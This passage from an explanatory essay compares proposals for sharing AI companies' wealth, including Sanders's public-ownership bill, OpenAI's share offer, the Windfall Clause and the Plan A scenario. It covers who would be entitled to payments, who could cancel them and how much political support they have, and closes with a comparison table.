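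This is a weakness in the argument, because a novelist in Nigeria contributed to the training data as much as one in Ohio. The US government can tax only companies within its reach and answers to its own voters, which explains why the scheme is national but doesn't justify keeping all the money. The bill also leaves unclear whether foreigners living in America would qualify.

Similar questions arise about the "royalty checks" that James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat, promised during the 2026 campaign. Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, reports that under Talarico's plan every American citizen would own a piece of the AI companies. Royalties, however, usually go to people who made something, wherever they live.

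*Plan A* does include foreigners. According to Benzinga, about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China initially receive an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The scenario leaves out China because China has its own AI boom. The first payment would exceed the World Bank's extreme poverty line, a large achievement. But by 2035 an American receives a hundred times as much as a foreign recipient. Dividing the same money equally among American and foreign recipients would give each adult about $73,000.

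A commenter on the forum post *Job-less utopia* explains that the scenario pays foreigners less only because its writers thought an equal payment implausible. That is a reasonable prediction about American politics. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system and for starting to plan it now.

Countries with few large AI companies could not copy Sanders's bill and would have to pay for most of their shares. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, has argued for a British sovereign wealth fund that would help people build their own capital. A £1 trillion fund paying out 5% a year would give each of Britain's 70 million inhabitants about £714 a year. Paying everyone the £25,000 a year that a single adult needs under the Minimum Income Standard would take a £35 trillion fund, more than ten times what Britain produces in a year.

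### Who could cancel the payments?

Social Security pensions continue unless Congress changes the law. Sanders's dividend would need a new vote every year, so legislators could stop it by doing nothing. The commission could protect the fund's shares from a hostile president for a while, but it could not make Congress pay the dividend. OpenAI's offer is even less secure, because without a special law the government could keep the income or sell the shares.

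Courts could enforce a Windfall Clause against a company that had signed it, although the owners might move their most profitable work to a company that hadn't. In *Plan A*, the permits depend on an agreement with China that limits computing power. If the agreement collapsed and governments lifted the limits, companies would have less reason to pay for permits. Alexander writes that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, so it can't show whether a less wise Congress would keep the dividend.

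None of these payments is close to starting. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If Congress does not pass the bill before it lapses in January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it. In July, Axios described the talks about OpenAI's shares as very preliminary.

The general idea has support in both parties. President Trump has proposed that the government own part of the AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers giving people a stake to giving them cash. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a Democratic congressional candidate's proposal to fund direct payments, job training and oversight of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*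 likens that plan to an insurance policy for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Voters may be willing to go further than most politicians. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) reports a survey in which most Americans favoured making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Agreeing on what to do with the money is harder than supporting the transfer, and a government would first have to settle most of the questions in this table. A dash means that the proposal gives at least a basic answer.

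| Question | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill | Amodei's basic income | *Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies it? | – | Why 5% is a fair share | Why half is a fair share | – | Why Americans should get more |
| What is shared? | – | Whether other companies join | – | Which companies, and at what tax rate | – |
| In what form? | Cash, services or something else | Cash or investment accounts | The split between cash and services | Basic income or capital accounts | – |
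| At what level? | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No amount | Forecasts, but no minimum |
| How does it change? | – | No rule | – | No rule | – |
| Who is entitled? | How to divide the money | All citizens or only children | Whether resident foreigners qualify | Everyone or displaced workers | – |
| Who can cancel it? | Whether owners could avoid it | Whether the state may sell the shares | – | What would protect it | What happens if the agreement with China fails |
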